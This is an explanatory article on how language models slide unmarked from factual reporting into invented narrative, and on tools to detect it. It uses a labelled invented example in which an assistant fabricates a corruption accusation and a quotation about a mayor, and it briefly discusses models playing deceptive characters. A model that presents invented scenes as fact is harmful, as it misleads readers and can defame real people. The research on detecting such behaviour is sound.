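# Detecting when a language model slides from factual reporting into storytelling

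## What does it mean for a model to slide from reporting into storytelling?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants built on such models, including ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions and also write stories on request. A slide is an unmarked change, within an answer or across a conversation, from reporting what is known to inventing a story. For example, an answer may start with dates and offices held that anyone could check, then a few sentences later include a scene, a motive or a quotation that nobody ever recorded, in the same confident tone.

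Hallucination is researchers' broader term for content that a model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported. A slide into storytelling is one kind of hallucination and a wrong birth year is another, and *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) points out that the kinds are not interchangeable. A sentence with the wrong year looks exactly like one with the right year, but a slide also changes the kind of writing, and that change might leave a trace in the words or in the numbers that the model computes while producing them.

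### How a model continues a text

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ … wₙ and returns a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Developers train the model on a very large body of human writing, so it in effect estimates how a document from that body would continue.

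Whether the document continues as a report depends on the text so far, including what the model has just written, because no step in this loop settles it separately. An opening in the style of an encyclopaedia makes another encyclopaedic sentence likely, and in the same way, one sentence of scene-setting makes a second one likely. Suppose the fourth sentence of an answer about a politician begins "That evening, alone in her office, she". Those words are much more common in novels than in encyclopaedias, so the likeliest continuation is one that would fit a novel, and the model can write it without any record of that evening.

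Language models have been trained on novels from the start. Roland and So (2026) recount in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a collection of some seven thousand novels, and that Google trained BERT on the same collection plus English Wikipedia. They also cite a journalist's count that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA are fiction.

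To see what the novels contribute, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words rather than continuing a text. Each was trained on two billion words, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on three parts Wikipedia to one part novels. Adding novels raised accuracy on unseen novels from 54% to 66% and lowered it on unseen Wikipedia articles from 65% to 63%. When the models generated sentences freely, the Wikipedia version produced election dates and chart positions. About half of the mixed version's sentences contained dialogue and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions, although three quarters of its training words came from Wikipedia. Fifty sentences from an old, small model can't be used to estimate the proportions in a current assistant, but they show how readily one set of weights produces a novelist's register, the variety of language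 that goes with a situation, when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

Newer training sets draw mostly on the web, where fiction proper is less common. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens from a public archive of web pages by format. Creative writing made up 1.9%, compared with 3.6% for encyclopaedia-style articles, 9.0% for news and 22.9% for personal blogs. Developers then filter web text for quality, and one filter the team examined nearly triples the share of creative writing, to 5.4%. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of the open model OLMo 2 took their web pages from the top tenth as ranked by a filter of this type, and added Wikipedia separately.

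The border between report and story is less sharp than these labels suggest. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million passages from an open training corpus on twelve narrative features. Reddit posts and Project Gutenberg books scored high on conflict and on events seen through a character's eyes, and low on anchoring in a particular time. Wikipedia showed the reverse. But on average, passages within a single source varied almost as much as passages across the whole corpus (a standard deviation of 0.96, where 1 would mean exactly as much). A blog post about a real divorce and a short story about an imaginary one can use all the same devices, so a model trained on both has a continuum to learn from, with no clear line between report and story.

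People then ask the finished assistant for both factual reports and stories. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) classified 573,453 English-language ChatGPT conversations and found requests for fiction in 34% of them.

### Fiction as pretended assertion

Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) explains why wording may not reveal a change from reporting to storytelling. Searle compares a *New York Times* report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which Second Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White potters about a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Both passages use words in their ordinary meanings. The reporter is making assertions, and anyone who asserts something must commit to its truth, be able to give evidence or reasons for it, commit to believing it, and not state what is already obvious to everyone. Murdoch pretends to make assertions, without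 intending to deceive, under conventions that suspend these rules and that her readers understand.

Searle therefore holds that no feature of wording or meaning makes a text fiction, since the same sentence could appear in a report or a novel. His claim is about what fiction is, so fiction may still have statistical patterns that a classifier can detect. He identifies a writer's commitments by asking what would count as a mistake. The reporter has made a mistake if Richard Nixon never existed, but Murdoch has not made one if Chase-White never existed. The test applies to each detail separately, so a story can contain real commitments. Conan Doyle made no mistake by inventing Sherlock Holmes, but he would make one if he had Holmes walk from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route.

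Some philosophers reject the pretence account and treat storytelling as a speech act in its own right. *Predelli on Fictional Discourse* (2022) discusses this dispute. It matters little for detection, because on either view reporting and storytelling are different acts that can use identical words.

A larger difficulty is that Searle's test for fiction depends on the author's intentions, and Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model has none in the literal sense. Readers, however, can still agree to treat a text as fiction. Someone who asks an assistant for a short story has joined in a pretence, while someone who asks why a mayor resigned has not, and can fairly hold every sentence of the answer to the rules of assertion. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, draws a similar line with its term "performative assertions", which, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *The Claude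 Constitution's Ethical Framework*, covers explicitly playing devil's advocate or another character. When a model slides into storytelling, nothing explicit marks the change, so the reader gets the content of fiction without having agreed to the convention that makes fiction harmless.

### The assistant as a played character

Shanahan and colleagues offer a way to describe such behaviour without referring to intentions. A developer can turn a model into a chat assistant by placing hidden text before the user's first message that describes a helpful assistant and often includes a sample dialogue. The model continues the text as that character plausibly would. In this sense the assistant is a role, or persona. Developers strengthen this persona with further training. Anthropic, for example, publishes a long description of the character it wants, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and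 colleagues, 2026), and uses it in training.

The hidden text is short, however, and a growing conversation extends or overrides it. Shanahan and colleagues therefore compare the assistant to an improvising actor and, more exactly, to a distribution of characters that fit the text so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. An assistant that says it has thought of an object usually has not settled on one. If the user asks for the final answer a second time, the assistant may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well.

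The same idea separates three kinds of false statement. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as champions. In that case, it is playing an honest character with out-of-date information. A model may also play a character who deceives, or it may make something up, which Shanahan and colleagues consider natural for a model without further training. Repeated sampling helps to tell these apart. The outdated answer stays nearly the same each time, while a made-up answer varies widely in meaning. A deceptive answer may also be stable, but asking questions in different contexts can expose it.

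Their paper concerns models before that further training, and they say the training's effect on the metaphor is unclear. A year later, in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan maintained the main point that a conversation does not fix one well-defined character at its start. One weakness of the role-play description is that it fits almost any statement, since some character would have said it. Role-play therefore explains a slide only when someone ties it to a measurement, as the resampling test does.

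### Four properties and an invented mayor

People who say that a model is "making things up" often conflate four properties: truth, frame, narrativity and persona. Truth is whether a sentence matches the facts. Frame is whether a passage is presented as fact or as pretence. Narrativity is how much a text reads as a story. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the mean of three ratings from 1 to 5, for agents, for the sequence of events and for a world that the reader can picture. A true story can score as high as a novel on this measure. Persona is the character whose point of view the model writes from.

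In an invented example, the public record contains two facts about Ilse Varnholt, mayor of Port Ansley: she took office in 2018, and she resigned in March 2023, a week after the council rejected her harbour plan. A user asks an assistant why she resigned. The assistant answers in five sentences, and the last three are made up.

| Sentence | Truth | Frame | Narrativity | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
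| 1. Ilse Varnholt became mayor of Port Ansley in 2018. | True | Fact | Low | Assistant |
| 2. She resigned in March 2023, a week after the council rejected her plan for the harbour. | True | Fact | Moderate | Assistant |
| 3. The vote frightened her, because she had already promised the contract to a friend. | False | Fact | Moderate | Assistant, with a narrator's view into her mind |
| 4. On her last evening she sat in the dark office, turning the key over in her hand. | False | Fact | High | Narrator |
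| 5. "I sold this town," she told her deputy, "and nobody even asked the price." | False | Fact | High | Narrator |

This is a slide because the frame never changes. It begins at sentence 3, which looks much like sentence 2 and contains an accusation of corruption. A detector that reacts to vivid prose would first flag sentence 4, one sentence too late. The persona column is the most debatable, since an assistant that tells a story on request is arguably still the assistant. If the user had asked for a short story, the frame of all five sentences would be pretence, but the entries for truth and narrativity would stay the same. If the mayor were real, a court might still read the story as a claim about her.

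Frame in this sense describes the exchange between the model and its reader. Whether anything changes inside the model at sentence 3 is a separate, empirical question, and most of the prospects for detection depend on the answer. If the model's activations shift towards those typical of fiction, a detector could use them to identify the slide. If the model processes the invented motive just as it processes a remembered date, only checking whether claims are true or supported by evidence will help.

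Crossing frame with truth isolates the harm:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Offered as fact | Accurate report: Varnholt took office in 2018 | The harm at issue: Varnholt's confession, given as an answer |
| Offered as pretence | Real detail in a story: the war against Napoleon in *War and Peace* | Ordinary fiction: Chase-White in his garden |

The harm at issue is only a false claim presented as fact. A guess presented as fact that happens to be true doesn't cause this harm, though it still breaks Searle's rule about evidence. Some researchers treat truth and framing as a single property. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, puts statements drawn from fiction in a class labelled "Neither", separate from true and false statements. That suits a study of how models represent known fictions, but it provides no category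 for a true statement within fiction, such as a fact about Napoleon in a novel.

A detector that tracks only one of these properties will flag text it shouldn't. One that looked only for falsehood would flag Murdoch's opening paragraph, and one that looked only for storytelling would flag an honest memoir. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on generated stories about science and found existing methods poorly equipped to tell legitimate narrative licence from factual error. The properties are also related. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) found that hallucinated replies are on average somewhat more story-like than accurate ones, and it interprets hallucination as a way of filling gaps in knowledge with a coherent story.

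### The tools

No one appears to have published a detector trained on the slide itself, so the evidence is about its parts: how story-like a text is, whether a name refers to anything real, whether a statement is true, and what role the model is playing. Some of these signals need only the model's output. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asks the model whether a thing is real or fictional, writes the start of the answer ("It is") for the model, and compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word.

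Other signals come from inside. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers, the activations, often thousands long. Written as a vector h, the list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off that point:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w set how much each number counts, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a probe for factuality using yes/no questions with known answers. It records the activations as the model reads each possible answer, fits w and b on 90% of the questions and keeps the rest for testing.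 It repeats this at each layer to find where the probe works best. The fitted w is a direction in activation space, and researchers call it a truth direction when it separates true statements from false ones.

The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen invented passage above a randomly chosen accurate one. Suppose a detector gives two invented passages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two accurate ones 0.6 and 0.1. The invented passage scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare slides are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

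Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, have a meaning that can be described. For example, Liu and colleagues cite one that an automatic labeller described as "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences".

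Both methods find correlations, and a model may carry information that it doesn't use when it writes. Ablation tests for this by removing a component's contribution and checking what the model then does worse. Since removing almost anything does some damage, Liu and colleagues compare the effect of each ablation with the average effect of ablating ten random sets of the same size. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes, and checks whether the text changes to match.

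Being able to detect a property in a model does not guarantee being able to control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) separated real from fake names perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but for hallucination, successful detection did not lead to successful control. Detection may be enough for a check that only has to flag a doubtful claim before anyone reads it.

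## Can the slide be seen in the words alone?

The simplest check for a slide would need only the finished answer, which is all most users of a commercial model see. Searle's argument implies that no particular wording makes a text fiction. But novels and reference works use the same words at very different rates, so a detector could look for a change in those rates partway through an answer.

### Counting the features of a register

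The linguist Douglas Biber set out the best-known way of measuring register in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). He counted 67 linguistic features in 481 English texts, then used factor analysis to find groups of features that rise and fall together. Each group became a dimension, one of which runs from non-narrative to narrative. Past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns, forms such as "had gone" and verbs of speech such as "said" all raise a text's score towards the narrative end. The score is the sum of how many standard deviations each feature's rate lies above or below the average. Fiction scored highest on this dimension, official documents and academic prose scored low, and biographies and press reports fell in between.

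These rates are reliable only over long texts. Biber's written samples were about 2,000 words each. In a twenty-word sentence, a second past-tense verb doubles the rate from 50 per thousand words to 100.

Classifiers that separate fiction from non-fiction also work best on long texts. Andrew Piper's *Fictionality* (2016) showed that simple counts of word types can reliably distinguish novels from non-fiction. However, the labels usually apply to whole books, so the classifier learns what novels are typically like rather than how to detect whether a given sentence is invented.

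### Rating how story-like a passage is

Narrativity ratings suit shorter texts. In *NarraDetect*, Piper and Bagga (2025) collected 13,543 five-sentence passages from 18 genres. They counted eleven genres as narrative, including novels, fairy tales and memoirs, and seven as non-narrative, including contracts, scientific abstracts and US Supreme Court decisions. Three trained literature students rated 394 of the passages from 1 to 5 on each of three dimensions of narrativity: agency (whether a few distinct agents actively experience the events), event sequence and world.

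Raters gave an average score of 5.0 to a scene from a spy novel in which a man hides beside a church and watches a woman shop for food. A philosophical passage about laws of nature averaged 1.2, and a passage on why the actress Katharine Cornell was wrong for the part of Antigone averaged 3.0. Individual ratings typically differed from a passage's average by about 0.4 points, and most averages fell below 2 or above 4.

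Piper and Bagga report accuracy as F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are narrative with the share of narrative passages that the classifier flags (1 is perfect). A classifier using BERT's representations of the text scored 0.97 on the human-rated passages. Another, given only parts of speech such as noun or verb, scored 0.87, so grammar alone is often enough to identify narrative, as Biber's work would suggest.

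The trained classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar material. Piper and Bagga trained and tested them on every pairing of their own data and two sets of Reddit posts, and F1 ranged from 0.90 down to 0.20. GPT-4, with no special training, scored 0.87 on NarraDetect but 0.58 on posts from a bereavement forum. Liu and colleagues found that five newer models matched the human ratings more closely, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.90 with the human averages, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4 in the original study.

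A current model can rate a five-sentence passage about as a trained reader would. Rating single sentences is harder, but catching a slide early depends on it. *Detecting Narrative Elements in Informational Text* (2022) is the closest test of this. It labelled 2,209 sentences from 46 news articles for complications, resolutions and successes, and its best classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.77.

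NarraDetect is also an easy test for this purpose, because it includes neither news reports nor encyclopaedia entries. About a third of its narrative passages (2,812 of 8,372) come from biographies, histories and memoirs. A perfect narrativity classifier would label all of these as narrative, however accurate they were.

### Are made-up answers more story-like?

A narrativity score could still help if invention and storytelling tended to occur together. In 2024 Sui and colleagues tested this on three collections of dialogue. Their score was the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is a story, as estimated by a classifier they trained on Reddit posts. The last column below is a rough calculation from their means and spreads, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

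| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean, hallucinated | Mean, truthful | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.65 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.64 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.53 |

Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that a reply is hallucinated from its narrativity:

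P(hallucinated) = sigmoid(0.368 + 0.631 × narrativity)

The paper describes the regression as covering FaithDial and BEGIN, although its 43,842 observations match the total for all three collections. The coefficient is 0.631 with a standard error of 0.059, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect is very small. Moving from FaithDial's average truthful reply to its average hallucinated one raises the predicted probability from 66.7% to 68.1%.

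The meaning of the effect is also uncertain, because people, not a language model, wrote the FaithDial replies. Other people then edited the replies to agree with a supplied source. One of the comparisons is between the replies and their edited versions, and the editing alone could create that difference. Suppose a reply about a lake says "my grandfather took me fishing there every summer". An editor who must keep to an encyclopaedia passage will delete that remark even if it is true, which makes the reply less like a story.

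The FaithDial means in the table avoid this problem because they compare different replies before any editing. But Sui and colleagues counted every reply without a hallucination label as truthful, including those that annotators had marked as generic or uncooperative. A reply like "That sounds nice" contains neither a false claim nor a story. BEGIN is the most useful of the three collections because it includes unedited output from language models, though one of those was GPT-2, from 2019.

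HaluEval has the opposite problem, since its makers had ChatGPT write false answers on purpose. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, compared such answers with ones that a person made up from memory. Marín used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar wording and topics close together, to check whether the false answer lay further from the question than the true one did. It did in 88–97% of pairs from HaluEval's question-answering part, depending on the embedding model, but in only 69–78% of the pairs with a human invention. Marín concludes that the high scores mostly reflect traces of the instruction to fabricate. Even with such traces to help, narrativity barely separated true from false in HaluEval's dialogues.

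Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on spontaneous errors by current assistants. Pooling results from other papers on "confabulation" would not replace such a study, because the word has several meanings. Sui and colleagues use it for an impulse to complete a story. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for an error that persists however the model is prompted, probably because the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

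### Does asking for creativity produce more errors?

Another approach is to make a model more creative and see whether it makes more mistakes. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) did this by raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen. The output became more imaginative and less reliable. Because a higher temperature adds randomness to any kind of text, this result is weak evidence about storytelling in particular.

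Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, found the reverse pattern. They gave 79 models the same 80 tasks and scored each output for imagination (novelty that the prompt allowed) and hallucination (unsupported content). On a typical task, the models that scored higher for imagination scored lower for hallucination (median rank correlation −0.63). They call imagination an "antidote" to hallucination, but a correlation can't show that one reduces the other. The correlation also compares different models, while detecting a slide depends on whether the story-like sentences within one model's answer are more often false, and the two patterns could easily differ.

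Encouraging a model to invent can improve its accuracy when the task is to guess. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) built timelines for 156 little-known people from an archive of Black writing, hid one event at a time and asked models to fill it in. Prompts that steered models towards hallucination brought their guesses closer to the recorded events. The best model's accuracy peaked at 59.7%, counting a guess as correct if its meaning was similar enough to the recorded event. A historian might welcome a list of such guesses, but each would be an unsupported claim in an answer to a factual question.

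The most direct evidence about real lives comes from a single case. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined 366 short first-person entries about her life. OpenAI models had drafted them from a template, two sample entries and a daily quotation. An AI auditor compared each entry's central scene with her memoirs, talks and other records.

| Verdict | Entries |
|---|---|
| The records support the scene | 12 |
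| Real people or settings, invented scene | 227 |
| Nothing in the records to support it | 108 |
| The records contradict it | 19 |

Some unsupported scenes may have happened but gone unrecorded. Later raters confirmed the overall failure rate but disagreed about the boundary between the two middle categories. Giving newer models excerpts from Renze's records lowered the failure rate only to 83.3%.

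The audit shows that models readily invent scenes when a template requires them and the facts are missing. It doesn't show that the narrative form caused the errors, because nobody asked the same models for a plain list of facts about Renze. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would ask one model the same questions about real people twice, once for a report and once for a story-like account, and compare the share of false claims.

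### Turning sentence scores into an alarm

To catch a slide, a detector has to follow the score from sentence to sentence. Quality engineers have a standard method for this, the cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The detector keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the narrativity of sentence t, and the total starts at 0. The allowance k is the score above which a sentence counts as evidence of a slide. The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. Suppose an answer has six sentences, with k = 2.5 and h = 1.5:

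| Sentence | Score x_t | x_t − k | Total S_t | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 | |
| 2 | 1.7 | −0.8 | 0 | |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.9 | 0 | |
| 4 | 3.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 | |
| 5 | 3.8 | +1.3 | 2.0 | Alarm |
| 6 | 4.1 | +1.6 | 3.6 | |

The scores jump at the fourth sentence, and the alarm comes at the fifth. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents low scores in a dry opening from offsetting later high scores. Without it, the total would be −2.7 after three sentences and 0.9 after six, and no alarm would come.

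A sensible k lies about halfway between the usual scores for reports and for stories. Liu and colleagues asked models for "a story" or "an explanation" about the same topics. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 3.5 for stories and 1.7 for explanations, so the midpoint of 2.6 is a rough guide for k.

A lower h detects the slide sooner but causes more false alarms. With h = 0.5, the alarm in the example would come at the fourth sentence, but any single sentence scoring above 3.0 would also set it off. With h = 1.5, a lone sentence would have to score above 4.0. Engineers usually choose h by deciding how long the detector should run, on average, before a false alarm. The standard tables for this assume that successive scores are independent, but vivid sentences tend to cluster, so a developer would have to measure the false-alarm rate on real reports.

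Scoring longer passages would make the scores less noisy but delay detection. In the example, the average of the first five scores is 2.36, below k, and the average of sentences two to six is 2.88. A detector that used five-sentence averages would not flag the slide until the sixth sentence.

After an alarm, the detector can estimate where the slide began. The usual estimate is the first sentence after the total was last at 0. Here that is the fourth sentence, which is correct. A system that holds back the answer until it is complete could then check everything from that point on. In the example of the mayor, though, the accusation of corruption comes in a sentence of only moderate narrativity. If that sentence scored 2.4, it would add nothing to the total, and the estimated start of the slide would come after the accusation.

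### True stories and false encyclopaedia entries

Better scoring and better settings would make these alarms faster and steadier, but two kinds of error would remain, one of which involves true narrative journalism. Suppose the mayor's deputy had told a reporter about her last evening in office. The reporter could then truthfully publish the same dark-office scene and quotation that the model invented, word for word. A detector that uses only the words must give both versions the same score. Such writing is common in journalism, and a truthful answer to "What happened on the night the *Titanic* sank?" will also have characters, a setting and a sequence of events.

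A model can also write falsehoods in dry encyclopaedic prose, ranging from a wrong year to a whole invented topic. *FictionalQA* (2025) had a model write up the same made-up facts in several styles, including news articles, encyclopaedia entries and blog posts, with instructions to make the encyclopaedia entry a close replica of a real one.

No threshold can handle both cases. If the true scene scores 4.5 and the false entry scores 1.2, a detector would need a threshold above 4.5 to pass the scene and below 1.2 to flag the entry.

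Other measures of wording also have difficulty with false statements written in the right register. Marín gives the example of an invented answer about an American retirement account. The flat 15% tax on withdrawals it describes is made up, but the wording is the ordinary vocabulary of financial rules, so the answer is close to the correct one in embedding space. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with one true answer and one common misconception each, Marín's main embedding measure scored an AUROC of 0.535, close to guessing. A more flexible classifier reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers in that set are longer and more cautious.

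The narrativity score can still flag an unexpected change of register, such as a scene in reply to a question about a date. Someone then has to check the claims by other means.

### Asking a model whether a text is fiction

A developer could also ask a language model whether the text is fiction. The model can use facts from its training as well as the wording. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this idea with 13 models. Each model wrote multiple-choice questions about invented concepts in 17 academic subjects and marked one of the four options as correct. Other models then answered the questions, although no real answer existed.

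The models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This rose to 86% when the model that wrote the question had first written a textbook-style paragraph about the concept, which the answering model never saw. The researchers tried 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models. The marked option was often the longest, but neither this nor any other simple clue explained the full result. The models could evidently predict one another's inventions. That is a problem for a judge model, which may find an invention plausible for the same reasons that another model produced it.

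The wording of the question also mattered. Zhou and colleagues added a fifth option saying that the concept did not exist, and models often failed to choose it. The models recognised the invention more often when the team showed them the invented paragraph and asked directly whether it described a real concept. A judge model will therefore probably detect fiction better if asked about it directly in a separate question than if asked as part of another task.

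Direct questions also had weaknesses in models of that period. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked nine models about 885 statements in several ways, including "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" None was perfectly consistent, and only two came close. One model confirmed a claim about Canadian butter, then denied it when the user said they believed it.

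*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that models judged real articles differently depending on their genre. To separate style from content, it had a model rewrite 50 real gossip articles as conventional hard news, keeping the facts as stable as possible, and gave both versions to four judge models. The same control would suit a detector of slides into storytelling. If the detector gives different verdicts on a true scene and a dry summary of it, it is responding to style.

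Even a judge model that ignored style would need a more specific question than whether the text is fiction. Most of the failed scenes in Renze's audit placed real people or settings in events that nobody could confirm. In such a passage, the events may be the only invented part, so a judge model could correctly answer that the person exists, and a detector of invented names would flag nothing.

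## Is there a signal for storytelling inside the model?

A model's activations might show a turn towards storytelling before its words do, or when its words don't show it at all. Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They searched three models for components that are more active on story-like text, then ablated those components. The models were GPT-2-Small (124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). All three are base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants.

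### Finding the components

The search covered neurons (the individual units inside each layer), attention heads and sparse autoencoder features. For each passage, the team averaged every component's activity across the tokens. They used 13,530 five-sentence passages from NarraDetect that three newer language models had rated for agency, event sequence and world.

The team then calculated the rank correlation between each component's activity and the narrativity of the passages. A correlation of 1 would mean the component's activity ranks the passages in exactly the same order as their narrativity scores, and 0 would mean no relationship. They kept every component with a correlation of at least 0.5. In Llama, this left 28 attention heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features (about 0.1% of its features).

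To test whether the models use these components, the team ablated them on the 394 passages that people had rated, none of which had played a part in the selection. For heads and neurons, ablation means setting the output to zero. For features, it means subtracting their contribution from the activation vector h at each token:

h′ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is how strongly the feature is active on that token, and the sum runs over the selected features. The team measured the damage by the prediction loss, the average of −log P(next token) over the passage, which rises when the model gives the actual next tokens a lower probability. If the components matter for stories in particular, the loss should rise more on passages with higher narrativity. The table gives the rank correlation between narrativity and the rise in loss.

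| Model | Heads | Neurons | Features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The pattern for features is strong and consistent across the three models, while attention heads contribute little. However, a rank correlation reflects the order of the effects, not their size. If the loss rose by 0.01 on a dull passage and 0.02 on a vivid one, the correlation would be the same as for rises of 1 and 2.

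The result is also partly due to how the team chose the features. They selected features with higher activity zⱼ on story-like passages, so the formula subtracts more from those passages, and removing more usually does more damage. The random sets contain the same number of features but lack this pattern of activity. A stricter control would ablate features chosen for another property that varies across the same passages, such as sentence length, and check whether the damage still increased with narrativity.

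### Asking for a story after removing the story features

The evidence from text the models wrote themselves is less open to this objection. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama 900 prompts, in pairs that differed only in whether they asked for "a story" or "an explanation" of the same topic. They left out GPT-2 because its output was often incoherent. The selected features were more active when the models wrote stories. The team had also grouped the features by the dimension of narrativity each tracked best, and each group's activity correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 with other models' ratings of that dimension in the output. Features found in existing passages also tracked how story-like the models' own writing was, which a monitor would need them to do.

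Ablating the features made the writing much less story-like. Across both kinds of prompt, average narrativity on the five-point scale fell by about 1.5 points in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, compared with 0.4 and 0.1 for random sets of features. Ablating neurons had less than half as much effect.

For example, when asked for "a story concerning repairing a bicycle", Llama normally responded with a first-person account in which the narrator swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. With the agency features ablated, it wrote that repairing a bicycle takes patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. With the event features ablated, it described a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to go to the park, but nothing happens to him. Ablating the world features changed little, and the narrator still gets a flat tyre and rides home.

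The effects of the three feature groups overlap. Ablating the agency features lowered the event-sequence scores of Llama's stories by 2.0 points, more than the 1.6-point drop from ablating the event features themselves. Having a character to whom things happen seems to matter most to how these models represent a story.

Ablation lowered average narrativity to about 1.2 in Gemma and 1.4 in Llama, below the 2.1 and 1.7 that the unmodified models scored when asked for explanations. After ablation, about 13% of Gemma's texts and 14% of Llama's were nearly empty or stuck in repetition, compared with 2% and 8% before. Excluding these texts made the average fall in narrativity slightly larger, so they don't explain it.

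Tests of comprehension also suggest that the damage is fairly specific. In one task, the model chooses the sensible ending to a four-sentence story. In Gemma, ablating the features lowered accuracy on the English version by 9.1 percentage points more than random ablation did. In Llama, the difference was 6.4 points. There was no comparable loss on elementary science questions.

### Does removing storytelling reduce hallucination?

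Sui and colleagues based their account of hallucination as narrative gap-filling on a correlation. Ablating a model's story features can test the account causally. If it is right, the model should become less likely to give false or unsupported answers.

Liu and colleagues ran this test on three benchmarks. They gave the model a question or a dialogue with a fixed set of possible replies, then calculated the probability the model assigned to each reply, adjusting for length. The model did not write any replies itself. It scored a point when the truthful or supported reply was the most probable. The table shows the effect of ablating the selected features compared with ablating random ones, in percentage points with 95% margins.

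| Benchmark | What the model compares | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | A true answer and common misconceptions | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| BEGIN | Replies that a supplied source does or does not support | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |
| FaithDial | A hallucinated reply and its corrected version | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |

The gains on TruthfulQA fit the hypothesis, but they amount to only 20 to 23 of its 817 questions. Both models also started close to the 22.6% expected from guessing, at 25.0% and 28.9%. The team made 54 such comparisons across all tasks and component types without correcting for multiple comparisons, so two or three would probably pass the usual significance test by chance. Style may also have contributed, since Marín found that the true answers in TruthfulQA are more cautious than the false ones. A model pushed towards dry exposition might favour the true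 answers without representing the facts any better.

The FaithDial result is the hardest for the hypothesis to explain. Sui and colleagues found that hallucinated replies were clearly more story-like in several collections, including FaithDial, where the corrections often removed the personal remarks that made them so. Ablating story features should therefore have favoured the corrected replies on style alone. Instead, it made Gemma slightly more likely to favour the hallucinated replies and had no clear effect on Llama. Neither model changed significantly on BEGIN, where the gap in narrativity was about as large.

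These results count against the claim that hallucination in general depends on the components used for storytelling. They provide much less evidence about gap-filling. In FaithDial and BEGIN, the prompt contains the relevant information, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* separates confabulation, which it links to missing knowledge, from "semantic illusion", in which a model gives a wrong answer although it has the relevant information. An invented motive for a little-known mayor would count as confabulation, which none of the three benchmarks was built to test.

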